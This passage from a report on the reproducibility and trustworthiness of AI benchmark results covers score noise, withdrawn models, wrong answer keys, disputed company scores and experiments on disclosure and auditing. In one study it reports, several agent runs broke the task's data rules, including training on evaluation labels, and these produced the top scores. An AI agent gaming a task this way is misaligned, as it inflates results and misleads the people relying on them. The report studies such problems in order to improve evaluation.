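| SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 2 to 5 |
| AgentLens | 5 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Largest benchmarks in Jais 3 | 3 | 0.2 or less | Under 1 |

Standard deviations from three runs are very rough, but the table helps explain why noise can make a comparison unreliable when scores are close and matter little when they are far apart. On *Accelerate Bench*, the same agents came first, second and last in all three rounds, and only agents with similar scores swapped places.

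Results on individual tasks can also vary between runs when the overall score barely changes. The five *AgentLens* runs had nearly the same overall score, yet 16 of the 32 pass-or-fail checks passed in some runs and failed in others. One set-up tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. A company could truthfully publish any of these figures, so readers need to know how many attempts the score covers and how the company combined them.

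A team that cares about one task cannot rely on errors cancelling out across hundreds of others. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They tested six pairings of agent and model, running each 52 times. Results typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than average results did between pairings. In comparisons of two pairings using only three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

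Ten of those 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on labelled examples that were meant only for evaluation. These ten included the seven highest-scoring runs, so someone who had run the agents many times and published the best result would probably have published a run that broke the rules. The violations left traces in the code the agents delivered but were not visible in the scores.

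### Reruns that are no longer possible

Rerunning an evaluation requires the original model and, if another model graded the answers, the original grader. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) reran three benchmarks of how well language models respond to people seeking mental-health support. On one, most results were within 0.05 of the originals. On another, results were nearly identical where the team could still use the original grader and model, but some scores changed by more than one point where it had to use a newer version of the model being tested.

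The team could not fully reproduce the third benchmark, because the companies that ran its graders had withdrawn them. Newer graders gave the same saved answers lower marks, especially for empathy and active listening. The models' ranking changed much less. When the team graded one set of answers using all three benchmarks' methods, the best and worst models mostly stayed the same. A rerun with a substitute grader may therefore support a claim that one model is better than another, even if it cannot confirm the published score.

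In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested whether eight open models gave consistent answers when asked to list the rules and conditions in a prompt. The service hosting the models withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, so others can still check the analysis, but nobody can repeat the study as designed.

Sarkar used the outputs to test the study's own conclusions and found that only one of seven held up well. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of random resamplings of the prompts, but the top model kept its place in only 68%. Sarkar had also measured some models more than once, and two reasonable rules for choosing which measurements to use gave different results for four of the eight models. The original ranking did not show the uncertainty from either the choice of prompts or the choice of measurements.

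### Repeatable and wrong

Some evaluations produce consistent scores when run again because they repeat the same mistake. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 tasks from four tool-use benchmarks, reading what the agent did at each step. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%. The disagreement rate ranged from 9.8% on τ²-Bench to 30.5% on LiveMCPBench.

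Two of the four benchmarks, τ²-Bench and BFCL, rely mainly on fixed checks, which give the same result whenever an agent does the same thing. In one τ²-Bench task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708 ($402 plus $306). The check required the number 1628, which included the cancelled flights, so it failed the agent and would fail any other agent that answered correctly. In another task, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without processing the returns. The agent passed because the database was unchanged and the scoring rules did not require the returns.

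Grading errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total score. Of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-Bench, eight marked a successful attempt as a failure and three marked a failed attempt as a success. The agent's score over the 112 tasks was therefore only about 4.5 points too low, although nearly a tenth of the verdicts were wrong. Another agent's score could be off by more in either direction, depending on which tasks it handles well.

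The researchers have an interest in this result because they offer their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which they say agrees with experts 95.5% of the time. They tested it on different tasks and mostly different models, so the figures are not directly comparable. Readers can check the flight example without trusting the researchers by redoing the addition.

Sarkar compared consistency with accuracy, using prompts in which some rules were explicitly labelled. Mistral Large 3 gave slightly more consistent answers than the much smaller Ministral 3 but found only 84% of the labelled items, compared with Ministral 3's 94%. Across seven models, however, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. This pattern depended heavily on one model that was poor at both, and seven models are too few to show how strong the link is.

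An earlier version of Sarkar's study also reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible for this task. The testing software recorded any answer that took longer than 60 seconds as a failed connection, and many newer models reason at length before they answer. If the time limit caused the failures, anyone who reran the software unchanged would probably have got the same result and confirmed the finding. Sarkar considers the time limit the most likely cause and has withdrawn the claim, but cannot test this explanation on the original models because the service no longer offers them.

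## Cases in which a published result could be compared with an outside check

When an outsider's score differs from a company's, either side may have made a mistake, or they may have measured different things. In a few disputes, enough information is public to tell which happened. These cases show some ways a report can mislead readers or a checker can make mistakes, but not how common either problem is, because disputed scores attract far more attention than confirmed ones.

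### o3's two scores on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024 with a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI disclosed some of the configuration when its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computing on each problem. Business Ghana, which quotes the remark, reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure.

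Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%, as Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported. This matched OpenAI's lower figure. Chance can't explain the 15-point gap between the headline score and Epoch AI's. If the first score came from the 180 problems in the November 2024 version of FrontierMath and the second from the 290 that Epoch AI used later, the standard error of the difference is

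√(0.252 × 0.748 / 180 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 290) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points, so the gap is about four standard errors.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more compute or a different set of problems. The change of problems probably explains only part of the gap between the two scores. A model that solves 25% of 180 problems solves about 45, and if the larger set kept those problems, they alone would give the model a score of about 15% on it.

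The model had changed too. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning benchmark, also found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December preview. Outsiders could not run the preview, so they could not measure how much each change contributed.

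Details of who had paid for the benchmark came out more slowly. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions. Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, it did not tell the public that OpenAI could see the problems and solutions. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum post, complained that contributors had not known about the funding. Epoch AI acknowledged that many had not, and that its contract would have allowed it to tell them an AI company was the sponsor.

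OpenAI staff denied training o3 on the problems or using them to guide its development. Epoch AI's April score is little help in judging this denial, because OpenAI also had access to most of the solutions for that test. A better check would use problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen, and Epoch AI was preparing 50 of these when it published its explanation.

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors and the public about sponsorship and data access from the outset. It now discloses on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and that xAI paid for an evaluation of its model Grok 4. For ChatGPT Agent, a later OpenAI product, OpenAI carried out 16 runs and Epoch AI graded them.

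### The Llama 4 that people voted for

In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors to the site write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 17-point lead over another would win about 52% of the votes between them.

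Meta had submitted a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" to LMArena. The name suggested that this was not the ordinary model but did not explain the difference. Users who tried the released Maverick were puzzled because it seemed worse than some models ranked below the experimental version. LMArena then published more than 2,000 head-to-head results and added the released version to the site. It said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

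The votes were genuine, and rerunning the test on the same version might well have given the same rank. But people could not download the model that earned that rank. Meta denied artificially boosting its results. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them.

LMArena, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. The April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says that the leaderboard lists only models that are publicly available or due for release within two weeks. Before an unreleased model is listed, the company must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score until it has tested the new one.

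### The best of 25 equal versions

A published score can be misleading even if the company releases exactly the model it tested. Suppose a company has 25 versions of a model, each of which would answer 60% of a certain kind of question correctly, and it tests each version on a different 100 questions. The scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. The highest of 25 independent scores is expected to be about two standard deviations above the true level, or about 70%.

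The company publishes that score along with the prompts, the settings and a 95% confidence interval. Every statement about the run is true, but the model is ten points worse than it looks. The interval gives little protection. Each version has about a 2.5% chance of getting an interval that lies wholly above 60%, so the chance that the best version gets one is

1 − 0.975²⁵ ≈ 47%

If anyone tested the winner on new questions, its score would fall back to 60% on average. Readers who knew about the other 24 versions could roughly correct the score themselves.

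*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that Chatbot Arena let some companies benefit from testing many versions of a model privately, seeing the scores and publishing only the best. The researchers collected a sample of the site's votes between January and March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google, which visitors were judging without knowing what they were. They saw no private tests by academic laboratories in those months and concluded that only certain companies knew private testing was possible.

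To measure the effect, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 in one test and 1,052 in the other, and four other models ranked between those scores. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes both the accusation of favouritism and the size of the effect. It says LMArena's policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also points out that the intervals around the scores of 1,069 and 1,052 overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that picks the higher of two noisy scores benefits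 from the noise.

The dispute over the size of the gain is easier to settle. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper gives inconsistent results for it. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the scores vary, and that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

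The experiment with identical models gives another estimate of the gain. Its intervals extend about 21 points to either side, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points if they are 95% intervals. The best of 25 equal versions would then gain about 21 points. LMArena's lower figure is plausible for models with more votes, since more votes reduce the noise. Either gain could move a model past several close rivals, but both are far below 100 points.

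*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that supports LMArena's side, distinguishes two reasons why the best of several versions scores highly. One is luck, which fades as new votes arrive. The other is that the version really is better, and according to the note, helping companies find it is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good defence if the company releases the version it picked, but it does not cover Llama 4, because Meta released a different version from the one it picked.

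Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company could test at once. LMArena adopted neither proposal. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. The 2026 policy extends this kind of mark to any model that a company tested anonymously before release. New votes help correct scores that were high by chance, but companies can still withdraw a private version without publishing its score. Readers therefore still cannot tell how many private versions were tested or which companies tested them, so they cannot count nondisclosure against any particular company.

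### GPT-6 Astra and the 99.9%

A case from September 2026 resembles the o3 dispute, but the outside check came much sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its new model, gave a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation ran the test itself with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort:

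| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The outside check confirmed OpenAI's score and showed how much it depended on the harness. At the same level of effort, changing the harness added between 36 and 81 points. Scores varied by up to 45 points across effort levels with the standard harness, but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, the score at maximum effort, while 99.9% is the score at high effort. OpenAI disclosed in its post that its scores were the highest at any effort level.

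The two harnesses suit different purposes. ARC Prize regards the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies' models, and the other as a test of what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. It now reports and labels scores from both. A reader who compared Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score on the standard harness would greatly overestimate the difference between the models. ARC Prize has a possible conflict of interest because AI companies sponsor its benchmark, though it has appointed an academic panel to audit its checks.

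Other numbers in the same announcement changed after publication. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some changes favoured OpenAI, and others raised Anthropic's scores. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections so that users could compare models properly.

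The FrontierMath changes look smaller when counted in problems solved. That part of the benchmark has 43 problems, two of them public, and all of the percentages fit a test of the other 41. The fall from 87.8% to 78% would then be a drop of four problems, from 36 to 32. The same calculation isn't possible for the hallucination rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card did not even give the number of test items.

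The archived copies show that the figures changed, but not which figures were right. OpenAI explained one change. It had raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, and was considering changing it back because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought last-minute changes were normal, but wanted companies to say what had changed about the test whenever they revised a score.

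### When the model was right and the answer key was wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and solutions. The researchers at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had made several mistakes, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score with internet access was 49 out of 50, and no agent solved the remaining problem.

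Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can introduce bias, because corrections can only raise the score and a wrong answer that matches a wrong key goes unnoticed. Such a match is unlikely to occur by chance here, since the answers were numbers that are very hard to guess. It could occur if the key and the agent shared an error, which is possible because some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems. One of the paper's authors works at Google DeepMind, but this is not an obvious reason to favour a model made by OpenAI.

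The corrections are also easier to trust because Chandra and colleagues published the problems and the full configuration, so another physicist can work through any disputed problem without relying on the specialists or the model. Chandra and colleagues warn that two prompts left some conventions unclear, that other prompts may too, and that they ran the full set only once per agent in each condition.

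FrontierMath had similar errors on a larger scale. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had rejected correct answers to one of the hardest problems, and it raised the scores of several OpenAI models. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, a total of 42% of the original 350.

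Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the benchmark was corrected, while the ranking of the models stayed similar. The errors had therefore mostly made models look weaker than they were. Both of o3's disputed scores, including the one from the independent check, came from the uncorrected benchmark and so may be too low.

Keeping the problems secret protected them from contamination but also meant that few people could spot the errors, which remained for about eighteen months. The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified were public and lasted about as long, so publication does not guarantee quicker correction.

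### Two gold medals at the same Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Both systems scored 35 out of 42 and solved the same five of the six problems (Willison, 2025). The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions by the criteria they used for students, while OpenAI, which had not officially entered, used graders it had recruited itself.

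The choice of grader mattered because OpenAI's system would have missed the gold standard if it had lost a single point. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind made this point, according to Maginative. Graders chosen by a company may be just as competent and strict as the coordinators, but an outsider has less reason to assume so. The equal scores don't show that both groups graded to the same standard, because the two systems wrote different proofs.

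Luong and Lockhart (2025) state in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the coordinators confirmed the solutions but did not validate the system, the process or the underlying model. The public therefore has only the company's word that the system finished within the students' limit of 4.5 hours. Luong and Lockhart also disclose that the system explored many possible solutions in parallel, had access to a collection of high-quality solutions to other problems, and received general hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. These details matter to anyone comparing the system with a student, though they don't make the proofs less correct.

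Google DeepMind published its solutions, so mathematicians can regrade them without access to the model, though they cannot tell from the solutions how many attempts the system made.

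## Experiments on readers: does methodological detail change what they believe?

Few people who read a test report will regrade the answers, so most judge the result from the report. Psychologists and economists have studied these judgements by giving people reports that differ in one feature and measuring how their beliefs change. A feature can increase trust without helping readers judge the result, because it can be just as common in reports of wrong results as in reports of correct ones. One well-known experiment tested a feature that was certainly useless for judging the result.

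### A meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 American adults online, all with a postgraduate degree and some experience of reading research reports. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson added a sentence to one randomly chosen abstract. The sentence introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

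The participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the abstract with the equation 4.7 points more than the other one. This is a modest effect, since the difference between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 21 points across readers. It also depended on what the readers had studied. The intervals below follow from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations:

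| Field of degree | Readers | Average gain from the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

The equation did not impress readers with technical degrees, and there were too few medical graduates to tell whether it impressed them. Experience of reading research gave no protection, since the most experienced readers, who had read over 100 research reports, were at least as impressed as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson points to a similar experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. Knowledge of the subject may therefore protect readers, though Eriksson did not test this directly.

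The added sentence also told readers that the researchers had built a model, and someone who can't follow an equation might reasonably give credit for the extra work. Eriksson did not test an irrelevant sentence in plain words, so the experiment cannot distinguish credit for extra work from awe of mathematics. Either way, readers gave credit for something they could not assess. A reader without statistical training is in the same position when a system card describes how the developer calculated a confidence interval.

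### Silence and needless complexity

According to the unravelling argument, readers should assume the worst about whatever a company leaves out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. A sender learns a secret number and either reveals it truthfully or says nothing, and a receiver then guesses it. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when it is accurate. Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many receivers guessed too high when the sender said nothing, unless they got repeated feedback.

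Farina and Leccese's *Hiding a Flaw?* (2025) ran a version with the numbers 1 to 5. Senders revealed 16.5% of the 1s and 2s, compared with 57.2% of all numbers. If each number came up equally often, about 78% of the hidden numbers were 1s or 2s, and the average hidden number was probably about 2. But receivers guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, so a sender with a 1 gained about two points by hiding it.

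In another version, each sender had two numbers and could reveal both, one or neither. This is closer to a system card, which gives some results and omits others. A receiver who sees a 5 next to a blank has an obvious reason to suspect that the blank hides a low number. Senders expected this suspicion and revealed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, about twice the share in the simpler game. But receivers were no more suspicious than before. Companies may therefore publish some bad results because they overestimate how carefully readers look for gaps, and they could stop if they realized this.

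Outside scores can make it safer for a company to withhold its own results. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) gave receivers a public hint about the sender's number. When the hint was favourable, senders disclosed less, and receivers who saw no disclosure guessed closer to the hint. Some receivers were less informed than they would have been without the hint. The loss was greatest when the hint was moderately reliable, because it was good enough to change beliefs but too noisy to replace the missing disclosure. A good rank on a public leaderboard could similarly make readers less curious about a company's unpublished tests.

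Full and truthful disclosure can mislead readers too. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) describes an experiment in which senders had to report a number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but could show either the number itself or up to 20 numbers that added up to it. Over time, senders with an 8 or more tended to choose simple reports, and those with a 3 or less tended to choose very complex ones. Receivers kept guessing too high when the number was low or middling, although they should have learned that a long sum meant a low number.

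About 13% of receivers did not realise that complexity was bad news and overestimated the average number behind complex reports. About 34% were overconfident and overestimated their own score on an arithmetic test. A receiver who hastily adds up a long sum and gets 7 should doubt the answer, because senders with a 7 rarely had a reason to hide it, but an overconfident receiver trusts the addition. Receivers kept making these mistakes even though they learned the true number after every round. Feedback had done much more to correct their beliefs about silence.

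The complexity in this game served only to confuse, but an evaluation of an AI agent may need many pages to describe, so a long system card is not bad news in itself. It is more suspicious when the company could easily have given a plain figure, such as the average score over all runs, but leaves readers to work it out from scattered tables. Vague wording can have a similar effect. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) found that senders profited from vague messages, which fooled the less sophisticated receivers. When senders had to be precise, their messages were easier to interpret, but fewer types of sender disclosed.

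### Admitting a conflict of interest

ISED and *Audit Cards* call for evaluators to say who paid them. A reader who knows about a conflict of interest can discount the result, but has to guess how large the bias is. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people discount enough. Some participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar and earned more for accurate estimates. Others advised them, and some of the advisers earned more if the estimates were high. In some cases, the researchers told the estimators about this conflict.

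Estimators who knew about the conflict did not discount the advice as much as they should have. Disclosure also made the advice more biased. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discounting they expect, and may feel morally freer to exaggerate once their interest is in the open. They tested both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, a news article about the 2005 study, Moore concluded that removing conflicts would be better than merely disclosing them.

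In some later experiments, feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduced the harm, as Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the objection matters for AI evaluations, where much of the bias may be unintentional. For example, an engineer might stop looking for errors once the score looks good, without lying to anyone. A reader who learns who employs the engineer still doesn't know how much to discount the score.

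Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They argue that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, and that it can still make matters worse. They also review the effects of American laws that made drug companies' payments to doctors public. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors there prescribed fewer of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. The federal law of 2012 hardly changed the average payment, but companies paid larger sums to fewer doctors. Disclosure therefore changed behaviour outside the laboratory, though not always as lawmakers wanted.

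The coin-jar result probably overstates the danger for a well-documented evaluation. An adviser who only names a figure can add a few dollars undetected, but an evaluator who has published the questions, the settings and the model's answers would have to falsify something that others can check. Admitting a conflict of interest is most likely to backfire when the report gives readers little more than a score.

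### Open data, badges and preregistration

*Credibility of preprints* cites a survey in which most American adults said they trust scientific findings more when the data are public. People do not always react as they say they will, and experiments on openness have had mixed results. Several of these experiments used badges, small symbols that a journal prints on an article. As *Signaling the trustworthiness of science* explains, the Center for Open Science offers badges for open data, open materials and preregistration.

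Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier experiments in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*. Badges raised trust among students and academics but had a weaker effect on the general public. Sharing materials, data and code raised trust in two large German samples, but less consistently in follow-up work. In three further experiments, both academics and the public rated open researchers and their studies as more reliable. Another team tested preregistration but drew no firm conclusion because its manipulation check failed. Telling people about psychology's reforms did not restore the trust they had lost after hearing about failed replications.

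*No harm in being self-corrective* describes a study in which people trusted psychology less after learning about proposed reforms. They may have been surprised that the reforms were not already normal practice, or may have thought them too weak. The text about reforms also began by describing failed replications, which alone could have caused the drop. An AI company that announces better testing might similarly lose some trust among customers who had assumed its earlier tests were sound.

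Wiechert and colleagues then ran their own experiments, with separate groups of people with and without doctorates and about 90 people in each group after exclusions. Everyone read invented criminal cases, each with a summary of a memory study that the defence lawyer cited. They rated their confidence in the study on a 100-point scale. The summaries varied in sample size, in whether they mentioned preregistration, and in whether the study was an original study, a replication or a meta-analysis, which combines many studies:

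| Change in the summary | Average confidence, doctorates | Average confidence, others |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of about 10 → about 1,000, first experiment | 43 → 70 | 53 → 68 |
| Sample of about 10 → about 1,000, second experiment | 50 → 73 | 54 → 65 |
| Preregistration not mentioned → mentioned | 55 → 58 | 60 → 60 |
| Original study → replication | 57 → 62 | No clear difference |
| Original study → meta-analysis | 57 → 64 | No clear difference |

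Sample size had by far the largest effect on what readers believed. Responding to it is sensible, though a large test can still have a faulty answer key. Replication increased belief only among people with doctorates.

Preregistration made no difference to people without doctorates. The data were about 12 times more probable if it had no effect than if it had one. For people with doctorates, the ratio was under 3, so a small effect remains possible. Everyone had read a definition of preregistration beforehand and passed a test on it. Their indifference may still have been reasonable, because the summary mentioned a plan but did not show it, and Wiechert and colleagues cite evidence that preregistered studies in psychology do not necessarily replicate better.

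None of these features affected how guilty people thought the suspect was. Average guilt ratings stayed between 45 and 50 out of 100, even though a larger sample raised confidence in the research by as much as 27 points. One reason may be that a general finding about memory does not establish whether a particular witness is wrong. The experiment also had no trial, discussion or consequences. Still, detail could similarly make an AI company's test seem more reliable to a customer without changing what the customer buys.

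### A checklist that nobody checked

A completed reporting checklist can also reassure readers. The ARRIVE guidelines, which many journals endorse, list what papers on animal experiments should report. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether asking for a checklist improves papers. In 2015 the journal PLOS ONE randomly divided 1,689 submitted manuscripts into two groups. Authors in one group had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where they had dealt with each item, before their manuscript could go forward. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial.

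The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Trained reviewers, who did not know which group each paper belonged to, compared the papers with the guidelines. No paper in either group met every requirement. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other. Of the 38 items, only the description of how the animals were kept clearly improved, from 52% of papers to 74%. Knowing which treatment an animal received is a common source of bias in measuring outcomes, but the share of papers reporting whether the person measuring them knew this stayed at about 19%.

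Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 301 came with a completed checklist. These papers complied about as poorly as the rest, so a reader would have learned very little about a paper's contents from seeing the checklist attached. PLOS ONE never compared the checklists with the manuscripts, and it let papers through even when the authors ignored two requests. The trial therefore tested the effect of requesting a checklist without checking it. Hair and colleagues cite a study of ten Nature journals in which reporting improved after a checklist became mandatory, and another study in which it improved when someone assessed compliance during peer review.

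The trial may have missed smaller benefits. The share of papers that explained their sample size rose from 3.5% to 7.5%, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect much larger changes, such as from 30% to 50%. Some items were also too unclear to check. On one question about the statistical analysis, two trained reviewers agreed no more often than expected by chance. Hair and colleagues recommend shorter lists of important items that reviewers can judge consistently, which would also suit STREAM's 28 criteria.

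### From students and online workers to expert readers

None of these experiments used a system card or an AI test report. Many of the participants were students or people working online for small payments, and the online tasks took only minutes. Eriksson, for example, paid 50 cents for about five minutes. A specialist at a rival company or a government institute has more time and more at stake, and can open the published code or rerun part of the test. Detail matters to such readers mainly because they can use it to check the results, and these experiments did not measure that use.

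Training seems to help when it fits the task. Technical graduates ignored the nonsense equation, and people with doctorates valued replication. Professional scepticism may help too. *How Does Management Voluntary Disclosure Behavior Influence Auditors' Judgments?* (2024) reports that investors and analysts often find companies' voluntary forecasts credible, whereas auditors in its experiment were more sceptical. But a single system card may cover virology, hacking, statistics and agent behaviour, and hardly anyone is an expert in all of these. A machine learning specialist may read the biology chapter more like Eriksson's humanities graduates than his technical ones.

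Readers probably do better in the disclosure games than they would with real reports. Players knew that the sender had a number, knew what the sender gained from a high guess, and in some versions learned the truth within moments. Readers of a system card often don't know whether an unreported test took place, and they rarely get such quick feedback. The checklist trial is easier to apply because it involved real authors and their papers. AI companies employ more people to write their reports than those authors do, but also have more to lose from an embarrassing checklist entry.

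To test directly how detail affects expert readers, researchers could collect evaluations that later proved sound and others that proved flawed, write a brief and a detailed report of each, and ask specialists who had not seen them before how much they believed the results. If detail raised confidence in the flawed results as much as in the sound ones, it would be making readers more confident without helping them tell the two apart. If it raised confidence mainly in the sound results, the researchers could remove one detail at a time to find out which ones had helped.

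## Experiments on auditors: payment, access and resources

Readers who cannot judge an evaluation themselves may have to rely on an auditor. Michael Power's critique of auditing left open how often auditors get things wrong. Economists measured this for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and tested what happened when factories no longer chose and paid their auditors. AI researchers have since used simulations to study how much an auditor needs to see.

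### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat began requiring yearly environmental audits of its most polluting factories. Each plant chose its audit firm, negotiated the fee and paid it. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report in a standard format to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

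Judging by their prices, many auditors seemed to be skipping the work. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

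- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

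Near the end, the colleges also took readings at plants under the usual arrangement, where auditors did not expect any check. Auditors had reported 73% of these plants as just below the legal limit for airborne particles (between 75% and 100% of it), but the colleges found only 19% in that range. The colleges found 59% of the plants above the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. Under the new arrangement, auditors reported 39% of plants as just below the limit, still well above the 14% that the colleges found.

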